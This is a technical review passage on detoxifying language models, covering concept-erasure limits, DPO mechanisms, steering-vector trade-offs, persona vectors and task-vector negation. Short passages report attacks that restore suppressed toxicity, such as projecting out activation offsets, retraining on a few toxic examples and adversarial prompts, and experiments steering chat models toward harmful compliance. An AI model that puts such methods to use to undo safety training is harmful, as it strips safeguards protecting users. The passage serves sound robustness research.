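This impossibility doesn't mean that perfect erasure must destroy most of the activation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines it as zero mutual information between the edited activation and the concept, which rules out every probe. It then gives an upper limit on what can survive:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

Here X is the original activation, Z is the edited one, and A is the concept. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If the four texts in the table are equally likely, identifying one takes two bits, one of which is its toxicity. An edit that completely removes toxicity can therefore keep at most one bit of information about the text, and deleting the first number keeps that full bit.

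Losing only one bit can still harm general capabilities, because the limit measures the amount of information regardless of its use. An eraser could also meet the limit by sending the football insult and the polite cooking text to one point, and the other two texts to another. This would remove toxicity and keep one bit, but the later layers could no longer distinguish football from cooking. The proof also assumes a finite set of possible activations, whereas real activations are continuous. The researchers' method reaches the limit only when the toxic and polite groups have matching probabilities, and in practice researchers have to estimate the distribution of activations from samples.

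On synthetic data, LEACE kept most of the useful information but left the concept easy for a nonlinear classifier to recover. Two nonlinear methods erased the concept much better but squeezed the representations into a small region and lost much of their content. In a test on Jigsaw's comments, the researchers removed information about religion, rather than toxicity, from OpenAI text embeddings so that a toxicity classifier would not depend on religion. Toxicity prediction became only slightly worse.

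### Results from disentanglement research

Disentanglement researchers want a representation in which each part corresponds to one underlying factor, such as shape or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2018) proves that nobody can learn such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data. This is the field's best-known negative result, and it seems to support Li and colleagues' doubt.

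The proof relies on different sets of factors producing identical data. For example, rotating two independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance by 45 degrees gives two new factors, each a mixture of the old ones, with the same joint distribution. A method that uses only the data can't identify the real set, and a representation that separates one set mixes the other.

This theorem is about unsupervised learning, so it applies only by analogy to DeStein, which uses labelled pairs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) presents the theorem as a reason to use supervision or built-in assumptions. But DeStein's pairs are labelled for toxicity and not for politeness, warmth or formality, so nothing in the data separates toxicity from those qualities.

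Sparse autoencoders are closer to the theorem's setting because they learn without labels, but they assume that few features are active at once, and the theorem doesn't rule out success under such an assumption. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states the theorem only for independent factors but says a similar result is expected for dependent ones.

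When two factors are dependent, researchers cannot reasonably require a component that encodes one to carry no information about the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that a component encoding only the shape of a fruit still carries information about its colour, since bananas are usually yellow. They therefore require only that the component give no further information about colour once the shape is known. They call a component minimal if it contains information only about its own factor, and sufficient if it contains everything the input reveals about that factor.

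By this standard, a toxicity component may predict anger, but no better than the toxicity label does. This is a fairer test than requiring the component to be uncorrelated with everything else, because a component can pass it even when toxicity and anger are correlated.

### Toxicity inside detoxified models

A model that writes toxic text less often may still be able to produce it. DeStein certainly leaves this ability in place, since it doesn't change the weights and switching off the edit restores the original model. Methods that do change the weights also seem to leave the ability in place.

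The best-known evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which describes training GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Training reduced average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the weights, and the "toxic vectors" in the feed-forward blocks were still there.

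Lee and colleagues found that the model had instead learned an offset, made up of tiny changes across many layers, that shifts the residual stream away from inputs that trigger the toxic vectors. This offset is very like a steering vector. Subtracting a toxicity probe's direction at the last layer gave a similar result, a toxicity of 0.245 at almost the same perplexity.

They then made seven toxic units easier to trigger by multiplying their input weights by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458 and perplexity hardly changed. The same change would probably make an untreated model more toxic too, so the test shows that the toxic vectors still work, but not that the model had mainly learned to avoid them.

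*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by the first study's lead author, disputes that part of the explanation. The team took four models that had not been trained for safety and set selected units to their average activations after DPO. Changing the 256 most toxic units did not reproduce most of the improvement, as it should have if avoiding toxic vectors were the main mechanism.

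| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic units changed | All units that push less towards toxicity after DPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 units account for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward units. After training, a little over half of these push less towards toxicity and the others push more. Selection partly explains the result in the last column, because Yang and colleagues chose those units for pushing less towards toxicity and left out the ones that push more.

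Both studies conclude that the toxic capability survives. Yang and colleagues call it "merely thinly masked", but they inferred this from how thinly the changes are spread and did not try to bring the toxicity back.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes REPO, a method that aims to remove the toxic capability itself. REPO trains a small classifier to tell toxic from benign continuations, token by token, from last-layer activations. It also trains the language model to make this classifier fail, while keeping the model's predictions on benign text close to the original ones. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity on the toxic half of the training pairs fell to 0.096 with REPO, compared with 0.151 with DPO.

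Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tried to undo the detoxification. One attack computes the average activation difference between the original and the detoxified model and projects it out, which targets the kind of offset that Lee and colleagues described. Another briefly retrains the model on as few as ten toxic examples. They report that REPO withstood retraining and optimised adversarial prompts where existing methods failed.

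This is good evidence that REPO hides toxicity more deeply than DPO does, but defeating one classifier during training does not prove erasure. Holstege and colleagues note that later researchers found earlier adversarial methods of this kind had not removed the concepts they targeted. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained models against toxicity probes and then fitted new probes, which again detected toxicity with high accuracy. They wanted toxicity to remain detectable, but their result means that a claim of erasure can only be tested with probes trained afterwards.

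### What "indirect" means

Li and colleagues call DeStein's separation indirect, and the word has a precise sense here: no step requires the activations to lose their information about toxicity or to keep their information about anything else. Three statements about this are proved:

- Adding a fixed vector removes no information about toxicity at the point where it is added, whichever vector it is.
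- An edit of the form Ph + b hides toxicity from linear probes exactly when it reduces the mean difference to zero, which adding a vector never does unless the difference was zero already.
- No edit can remove all information about toxicity and fully preserve an attribute that is correlated with it.

These proofs don't cover what a model writes. In theory, a steered model could never produce a toxic sentence and still pass every test of its other abilities, even if its activations distinguished insults from polite remarks as well as they did before steering. It would need that distinction anyway to recognise an insult in a user's message. Nobody has proved that steering can't achieve this, or that the vector DeStein computes comes close.

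## The cost to general capabilities

When Li and colleagues applied DeStein to LLaMA2-13B, its MMLU score fell by 2.7 points. That figure doesn't show how the loss depends on the strength of the steering or on the vector. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) conclude from a general derivation that weak steering improves behaviour in proportion to its strength, while accuracy on unrelated questions falls only with the square of the strength. Only a small steering vector would then offer a good trade-off. But the derivation depends on the assumption that steering affects unrelated answers at random, which may not hold for a vector computed from biased pairs.

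### A lower bound on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues give every answer a score of +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is not. The behaviour B is the average score, so a model that replies politely 25% of the time and insultingly 75% of the time has B = −0.5. If B₀ is the behaviour without steering, their first theorem states that steering with strength r gives

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is S-shaped. It is almost straight around zero and flattens out towards 1. The theorem needs two assumptions:

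- Steering changes the last layer's activation by a vector of length λr, so doubling the strength doubles the change. In Llama 2 13B this was roughly true at small strengths.
- The change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one. Along the direction of the change, the vector that the model stores for any aligned answer lies at least a distance Δ beyond the vector for any misaligned answer.

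The second assumption is demanding because it requires the push to go in the right direction for the given prompt, while a mean difference is only right on average over the training pairs. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates some misplaced answers, but only if those answers have low probability and the strength of the push stays below a limit.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer against a misaligned one by at least e^(Δλr). With B₀ = −0.5, the odds start at 1 to 3. If Δλ = 1 and r = 1, they rise to at least 2.72 to 3, which means a behaviour of at least −0.05. The published formula gives 0.42 instead, because the theorem leaves out a division by two. The proof in the appendix ends with Δλ/2. Correcting the formula keeps the shape of the curve, but reaching any given point on it takes twice the steering strength that the published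 version implies.

### An upper bound on accuracy

The second theorem is about questions that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour. If the model gives the correct answer with probability P₀ before steering, then afterwards

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)]

This theorem also assumes that the last-layer change has length λr, and that it pushes each of the T most probable answers up or down at random, with standard deviation σ per unit of change. Together, these T answers have probability 1 − ε. Some wrong answers become more probable relative to the correct one, and others become less probable. α is the share of the wrong answers' probability that belongs to the smaller of these two groups, and β measures how far the groups move.

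The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, because it fails when the correct answer gets the largest or smallest push. For a question with four options (T = 4), the probability is one half.

The loss grows with the square of the steering strength because opposing changes nearly cancel. If a correct answer has probability 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.1 each, steering that raises one wrong answer's score by x and lowers the other's by x changes the correct answer's probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1eˣ + 0.1e⁻ˣ). One wrong answer's gain nearly offsets the other's loss, so the correct answer loses only 0.02 at x = 0.5 and 0.08 at x = 1, roughly four times as much for twice the x.

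The table works through both bounds with Δλ = 1, B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, ε = 0 and λσβ = 0.5.

| Strength r | Behaviour at least (as published) | Behaviour at least (from the proof) | Accuracy at most (α = 1) | Accuracy at most (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The theorem doesn't cover the column for α = 1, though that column starts from the true accuracy and is the easiest to read. Since α is the share of the smaller of two groups, it can't exceed 0.5. At α = 0.5, the upper bound stays above the original accuracy of 0.8 until r reaches about 2.8, so the theorem doesn't prove any loss below that strength.

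### Why a small vector can be worth its cost

If the α = 1 column describes a typical question, raising r from 0 to 1 improves behaviour by 0.45 and lowers accuracy by 0.02. Raising r from 2 to 4 improves behaviour by about as much, 0.48, but lowers accuracy by 0.16. DeStein's results follow a similar pattern. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered toxicity by 0.156 and increased perplexity by 5 points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered toxicity by 0.163 and increased perplexity by 34.

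The theorems don't prove that a small vector does little harm. They give an upper limit on accuracy, which can show that strong steering must do harm but can't rule out harm from weak steering. Support for the claim that small vectors do little harm comes from the cancellation argument and from experiments.

Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2 13B, its chat version and two Llama 3.1 8B models. They made the base models less harmful and less racist, and the chat models more harmful and more racist. Each vector was a principal component of the activation differences between 128 pairs, rather than their mean. They measured behaviour by recording whether the models complied with 100 harmful instructions or agreed with 100 racist statements. They measured accuracy as the probability the models assigned to the correct letter on MMLU questions in subjects such as international law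 and medical genetics.

Accuracy and scores on a programming test were highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. At r = 2.5, behaviour had changed from negative to positive, and Wolf and colleagues judged the drop in accuracy "still not too great".

These results support the practical advice better than they support the first theorem. Fitting the formula to the behaviour curves gave values of Δλ from 0.5 to 3, but measuring it directly gave only 0.1 to 0.4. Even with Δλ at 0.4, the corrected bound at r = 2.5 guarantees only a rise from −0.5 to −0.05, so steering worked much better than the theorem can explain. The smooth curve for harmful instructions isn't strong evidence for the theorem either. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each instruction flipped from one response to the other at a particular strength, and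 the curve is an average over 100 such flips. The fitted and measured values were closer for the accuracy bound, where λσβ was between 0.33 and 0.66 when fitted and between 0.1 and 0.4 when measured.

### When side-effects are not random

The cancellation fails if steering pushes the wrong answers in the same direction. In the example with two wrong answers, raising one logit and lowering the other by 0.25 lowers the correct answer's probability by 0.005. Raising both by 0.25 lowers it by 0.043, more than eight times as much, while lowering both would make the model more accurate. These systematic effects grow roughly in proportion to the steering strength, so they aren't negligible at small strengths.

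DeStein's vector probably has systematic side effects, because the polite rewrites in its pairs also tend to be more positive than the originals. If users asked for blunt reviews of bad restaurants, the reviews would then consistently come out kinder than they wanted.

Wolf and colleagues checked their assumption on MMLU questions and found that the score changes of the ten most probable tokens, relative to the correct one, were roughly normally distributed. But randomness is most plausible on multiple-choice questions, because the correct letter varies from question to question and there is no reason for a push towards politeness to favour the wrong one. This argument does not apply to writing tasks.

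*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents *SteerScope*, a test suite whose results provide evidence that the side effects of steering are not purely random. Some weak interventions improved the model on measures unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses. Random noise would on average do the same damage in both directions.

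Ong, Sim and colleagues studied side effects on a larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They computed mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as explaining in depth or disclosing uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and another language model rated every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

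Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs showed a significant side-effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, so the side-effects come from the vectors' content rather than from disturbing the model in general. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance, so the side-effects are clearly not independent noise. This is only indirect evidence about Wolf and colleagues' assumption, which concerns answer tokens rather than styles of behaviour.

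Ong and colleagues also tested whether the angle between two steering vectors predicts their side-effects. The angle explained at most 19% of the variation, or 23% with the best of several adjustments. Two vectors have only one angle between them, but steering with the first often affects the second's trait differently than the reverse. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A small cosine between a toxicity vector and the vector for a useful trait is therefore weak evidence that steering with the toxicity vector won't harm that trait.

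### Persona vectors: steering during use or during training

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme helped develop persona vectors, which are mean differences for character traits such as sycophancy (habitually agreeing with the user) and hallucination (habitually making things up). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from only a description of the trait in words and uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

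Developers can subtract a persona vector while the model is in use, much as DeStein does with toxicity. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. If the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, with 20 rephrased conversations per fact. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. The researchers then increased the strength of each method until hallucination was back at its original level:

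- Subtracting the vector during use reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score.
- Steering during training left accuracy on the new facts at 79% and largely preserved the MMLU score.

This comparison is fairer than one at equal strength because both methods suppressed hallucination equally. The drop to 37% also looks like a systematic side effect. Chen and Arditi point out that new facts and invented ones are similar for the model, since both lie outside what it originally learned. A vector that suppresses invention may therefore also suppress recall of recent facts.

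In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), steering during training even raised accuracy on a question-answering dataset from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs. The researchers could not fully explain the gain but suggest that the steering vector may prevent overfitting.

But a stable MMLU score doesn't mean that nothing else has changed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the training-time method on three models at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. Meanwhile, steering against hallucination changed how often the models complied with harmful requests on the HarmBench test:

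| Model | Compliance without steering | Compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, so the vector affected refusals more than hallucination, its target. This side effect is welcome, and Tang and colleagues think it may largely undo damage from the fine-tuning data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell on another safety test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

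### How much steering costs on benchmarks

Published estimates of how much steering reduces general capabilities vary widely. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found average changes in reasoning below 2%. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) found that steering with sparse autoencoder features reduced MMLU accuracy from 64% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 86% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Prompting for the same behaviour did not reduce accuracy.

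Part of the difference probably comes from how Siu and colleagues chose the strength. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This filter removes the settings most likely to damage reasoning, which partly explains the low figure. Without the filter, unintended changes often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target reduced these changes again for most behaviours, which supports Li and colleagues' suggestion of combining DeStein with a classifier.

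Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, instead chose the strength that best controlled the target behaviour and kept it fixed. They measured capability with four benchmarks, including MMLU. Contrastive activation addition, which uses a mean difference, often caused almost no loss of capability on Llama models, while methods based on principal components caused more. In a comparison on refusal, contrastive activation addition passed the capability test on all four models and inference-time intervention failed it on all four. So a mean difference isn't an especially damaging choice of vector, at least at a single layer. None of these results cover editing every layer, as DeStein does.

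SteerScope compares 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and includes prompting as a baseline. Yang, Jiang and colleagues had the models work 500 concepts into their answers, and a judge rated the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2. On the smaller model, at the strength that worked best overall, the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting with a written instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Newer methods that learn the vector by training achieved more control than prompting, but always with larger side effects overall.

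For someone using a current chat model, the obvious alternative to DeStein is to ask the model to be civil. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT2-large, which doesn't reliably follow instructions, so this was hardly an option for them. These benchmarks also mostly test adding concepts or styles, and suppressing toxicity may affect general capabilities differently.

### Failures on single inputs

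Steering can improve the average even if it does nothing or has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. If a vector improves the score by 2 points on half of the inputs and worsens it by 1 point on the other half, the average still improves by 0.5 points.

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured how far steering moved each input in 40 datasets, and what share of each dataset's inputs it moved the wrong way. According to the summary in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering has the opposite of the intended effect for some concepts, and spurious biases explain much of how well it works on a given input. The variation in steering's effect between inputs was moderately correlated across two models, at about 0.47, so it depends partly on the dataset and not only on the model.

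Sprejer and colleagues found similarly uneven effects. Their behaviour ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so steering usually either worked completely or did nothing. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, responses to harmful instructions also flipped one by one, at different steering strengths. A single strength for all prompts will therefore be too weak for some and needlessly strong for others, which fits DeStein's equal rise in perplexity on toxic and harmless prompts.

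The training pairs can help predict whether steering will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that datasets whose pairs agree in direction are easier to steer with and yield a stable vector from fewer examples. Toxicity covers profanity, threats and contempt, so its pairs may agree less than those of a narrower behaviour. For detoxification, it would be useful to know the share of prompts on which the vector makes the output more toxic. Expected maximum toxicity doesn't show this because it is an average over prompts.

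### What the usual tests miss

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that a steering method should preserve general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under unusual conditions. Most earlier papers checked only general abilities. Goyal and Daumé steered chat models to stop refusing harmless requests. Steering with the mean difference changed MMLU accuracy by at most 7 points and safety on plainly harmful requests by at most 8, but safety fell considerably more when the harmful requests were adversarial.

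For detoxification, the related abilities include recognising insults, discussing racism or abuse, and writing about groups that toxic text often targets. A steered model asked about an insult may judge it milder than it is, because the vector moves the insult's activations towards those of polite text.

Siu and colleagues test models on ToxiGen, which asks them to agree or disagree with toxic statements about demographic groups, and on BBQ, which asks questions that invite stereotyped answers. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model became far more likely to agree with the toxic statements, even when they steered it only on selected prompts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing stereotyped answers could increase agreement with toxic statements. These experiments did not steer against toxicity, but they show that steering can substantially change a model's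 treatment of minority groups while barely changing its reasoning scores.

Older detoxification methods caused this kind of harm too. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found, using both automatic measures and human raters, that detoxified models had become worse at handling prompts in African-American English and prompts that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues traced the failures to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets, where a dialect or the name of a group often appears alongside a toxic label. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that a toxicity classifier's biases pass into models detoxified with it. Welbl and colleagues also warned that automatic toxicity scores were already so low that reducing them further would mean little, since the scores differ from what people perceive as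 toxic.

DeStein could have the same problem if GPT-4 rewrote dialect as standard English in any of the pairs, because DeStein adds the resulting vector to every text.

Xu and colleagues also concluded that detoxification makes models more brittle on text unlike their usual input, and the SteerScope results for other languages fit that pattern. Yang, Jiang and colleagues applied vectors from English examples to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Mean-difference vectors had almost the same effect on the target concept as they did in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

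A dialect differs less from standard English than Korean does, so the vector may degrade the model less for its speakers. DeStein's published measures don't show whether it does. A simple, direct test would be to compare how much the vector raises the model's perplexity on inoffensive posts in African-American English and on standard English versions of the same posts. A larger rise on the dialect would mean that the vector penalises the dialect as well as toxicity.

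## The same subtraction performed on weights

DeStein adds its vectors every time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A related group of methods does the subtraction once, on the weights, so the resulting model runs at the usual speed. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction. This requires a toxic dataset but no parallel pairs, so it avoids the hardest step in DeStein. However, the difference in weights contains everything the copy learned from the dataset, not only toxicity.

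### How a weight edit differs from a steering vector

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of edit in one formula. A linear layer turns an activation h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔWh to the output, an amount that depends on the text. Adding a steering vector v is the same as changing the bias from b to b + v.

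Because a weight edit's effect depends on the text, it could in principle leave harmless prompts unchanged, which DeStein does not. In the simplest case, ΔWh is a fixed vector u multiplied by a score w·h. If the score is 2 for an insult and 0 for a recipe, the edit adds 2u for the insult and nothing for the recipe, whereas a steering vector shifts both equally. A weight edit could also delete a direction, as GLOSS does. But subtracting fine-tuned weights isn't designed to do either, so only experiments can show whether it does.

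### Negating a task vector

The basic method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They define a task vector as the change in a model's weights produced by fine-tuning:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it gives a model with weights θ(original) − λτ, which should be worse at the task, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction.

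For detoxification, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, the model in DeStein's main test, on online comments from the public Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. They scored 1,000 texts generated by each edited model with Detoxify and measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
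| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments unlikely | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtracting the task vector cut the share of toxic texts to a sixth of its original value and raised perplexity by only 0.5. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction in weight space matters. Training the model directly to avoid toxic comments destroyed its ability to write. None of that model's output counted as toxic, but its average toxicity score was 0.45, presumably because Detoxify's scores aren't meaningful for gibberish.

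These figures aren't comparable with DeStein's. Ilharco and colleagues count toxic texts individually, while DeStein scores the most toxic of 25. Ilharco's perplexity figure measures how well the edited model predicts Wikipedia rather than how fluent its own output is, so a model could score well and still write oddly after a hostile prompt. The method has nonetheless become a standard baseline for later detoxification work such as UniDetox.

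### Splitting the toxic module in two

A model that writes toxic or false text still has to write coherently, so subtracting everything it learned may also remove some of that coherence. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called Extraction-before-Subtraction, which tries to subtract only the harmful part.

They worked with LoRA modules, which are small sets of added weights that developers train instead of the whole model. On LLaMA-7B, each module had 0.124% as many parameters as the model. An "expert" module learned from ordinary instructions and answers, and an "anti-expert" learned from toxic ones. Each module amounts to a matrix, and the method goes through the two matrices row by row. For an expert row v⁺ and the matching anti-expert row v⁻, it takes four steps:

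1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum points halfway between the two and stands for the general capability that the modules share.
2. Project v⁻ onto that shared direction. The result is the anti-expert's general part.
3. Subtract the general part from v⁻. The residue is supposed to be the deficiency, in this case toxicity.
4. Subtract λ times the residue from v⁺.

Suppose the expert row is (1, 0) and the anti-expert row is (0.6, 0.8). Both already have length 1, so adding them gives the shared direction, (1.6, 0.8). Projecting the anti-expert row onto this direction gives a general part of (0.8, 0.4) and leaves a residue of (−0.2, 0.4). Subtracting the residue from the expert row gives (1.2, −0.4). Subtracting the whole anti-expert row instead gives (0.4, −0.8), which removes more than half of the expert row's first component.

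The four steps reduce to something simpler. If u⁺ and u⁻ are the rows scaled to length 1, the residue always equals

(|v⁻|/2) × (u⁻ − u⁺)

The method therefore subtracts a multiple of "toxic minus ordinary", which is DeStein's contrast computed on weights. It also strengthens the expert, which is why the first number in the example rose from 1 to 1.2. The method never checks whether the part it labels general really is general. The formula produces a general part of (0.5, 0.5) even for the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have no direction in common.

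Hu and colleagues tested toxicity on 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and counted a response as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.8. They trained two experts on the instruction datasets Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM.

| Toxic responses | Alpaca-GPT4 expert | WizardLM expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Direct subtraction, best strength | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Refined subtraction, strength 1 | 9.0% | 13.5% |
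| Refined subtraction, best strength | 6.0% | 10.5% |

With one response per instruction, the best result in the Alpaca-GPT4 column is 12 toxic responses, down from 25, while direct subtraction gives 20. The gap between 12 and 20 could be due to chance, and so could WizardLM's improvement from 29 to 21. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best strengths using the same 200 instructions, which slightly favours every method in the table.

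The refined method's clearer advantage is that it can be applied at much higher strengths. In the truthfulness tests, direct subtraction produced repetitive text at strengths above 0.6, while the refined method's text stayed fluent as the strength rose. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that direct subtraction reduced toxicity slightly more at equal strength.

There is less evidence on general capabilities. Hu and colleagues measured next-token accuracy, MMLU, two reasoning tests and instruction following, but only on models from which they had subtracted untruthfulness. The refined method scored slightly lower on reasoning and higher on instruction following, and neither method caused a significant loss overall. They ran these tests at strength 1, while the 6% toxicity result required strength 2. The only capability check they describe for detoxification is that the output didn't repeat itself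 too much.

### What the residue contains

The subtraction leaves whatever distinguishes the two modules, so the result depends on how their training data differed, much as DeStein's vector depends on the pairs.

For untruthfulness, ChatGPT wrote false answers to the same instructions that the expert was trained on, so the two modules differed mainly in the answers. For toxicity, Hu and colleagues used an existing dataset that pairs toxic comments from Civil Comments with instructions ChatGPT invented to fit them. The expert was trained on different instructions, with answers written by a language model. The toxicity modules therefore differed in topic and style as well as in toxicity, and the residue probably includes some of the difference between how an angry commenter and a helpful assistant write. Subtracting it may reduce toxicity partly by making the model sound even more like an assistant.

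Without parallel pairs, the shared side-effects that a careful rewriter tries to keep out of each pair go into the weights. The capability tests cover only the subtraction with the better-matched data.

Another result suggests that the residues overlap. When Hu and colleagues subtracted both untruthfulness and toxicity from the Alpaca-GPT4 expert at strength 1, toxic responses fell to 7% in one order and 5% in the other, compared with 9% after subtracting toxicity alone. If the residues were separate, removing untruthfulness should not have affected toxicity. The differences are only a few responses each, so the evidence is weak. The order can matter because the second extraction starts from an expert already changed by the first.

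### Other definitions of the general part

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, look for the general part in the original model's weights. They first fine-tune the model on non-toxic comments, so that it learns the format, and apply singular value decomposition to each weight matrix:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a principal component that responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. The researchers then express the toxic task vector in terms of the same directions, as UᵀΔWV, and zero out every entry smaller than 3% of the largest. They subtract what remains from the model they had fine-tuned on non-toxic comments.

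The method assumes that large changes during fine-tuning reflect the undesired knowledge, because a pre-trained model already has general knowledge and more training changes that little. But the models also wrote toxic text before fine-tuning. OPT-1.3B, one of the models tested, did so 15.5% of the time. The size of a change shows how much the new data differed from what the model already did, so an unfamiliar comment format would produce large changes too.

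The results on OPT-1.3B, all at strength 0.6, show how little the filter contributes:

| Method | Toxic responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 12.52 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 16.65 |
| Ethos without the filter | 1.0% | 12.68 |
| Ethos | 0.0% | 12.59 |

Relative to plain negation, the unfiltered version lowers perplexity by about 98% as much as Ethos does. It differs from plain negation only in the added training on non-toxic comments.

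A simple calculation suggests why that helps so much. Suppose training on any comments from this source, toxic or not, shifts the weights by c. At strength 0.6, plain negation shifts the model by −0.6c, away from online comments in general. The unfiltered version shifts it by c − 0.6c = 0.4c, leaving it between the original model and one trained on comments. So the benefit comes mostly from contrasting toxic with non-toxic text from the same source. Gao and colleagues report that the filter helps more at higher strengths.

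A third approach defines the general part by comparison with other fine-tuned models. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, used seven publicly available versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on material such as physics books and general instructions. They removed the directions that the toxic task vector shares with these models' task vectors, then subtracted only the remainder.

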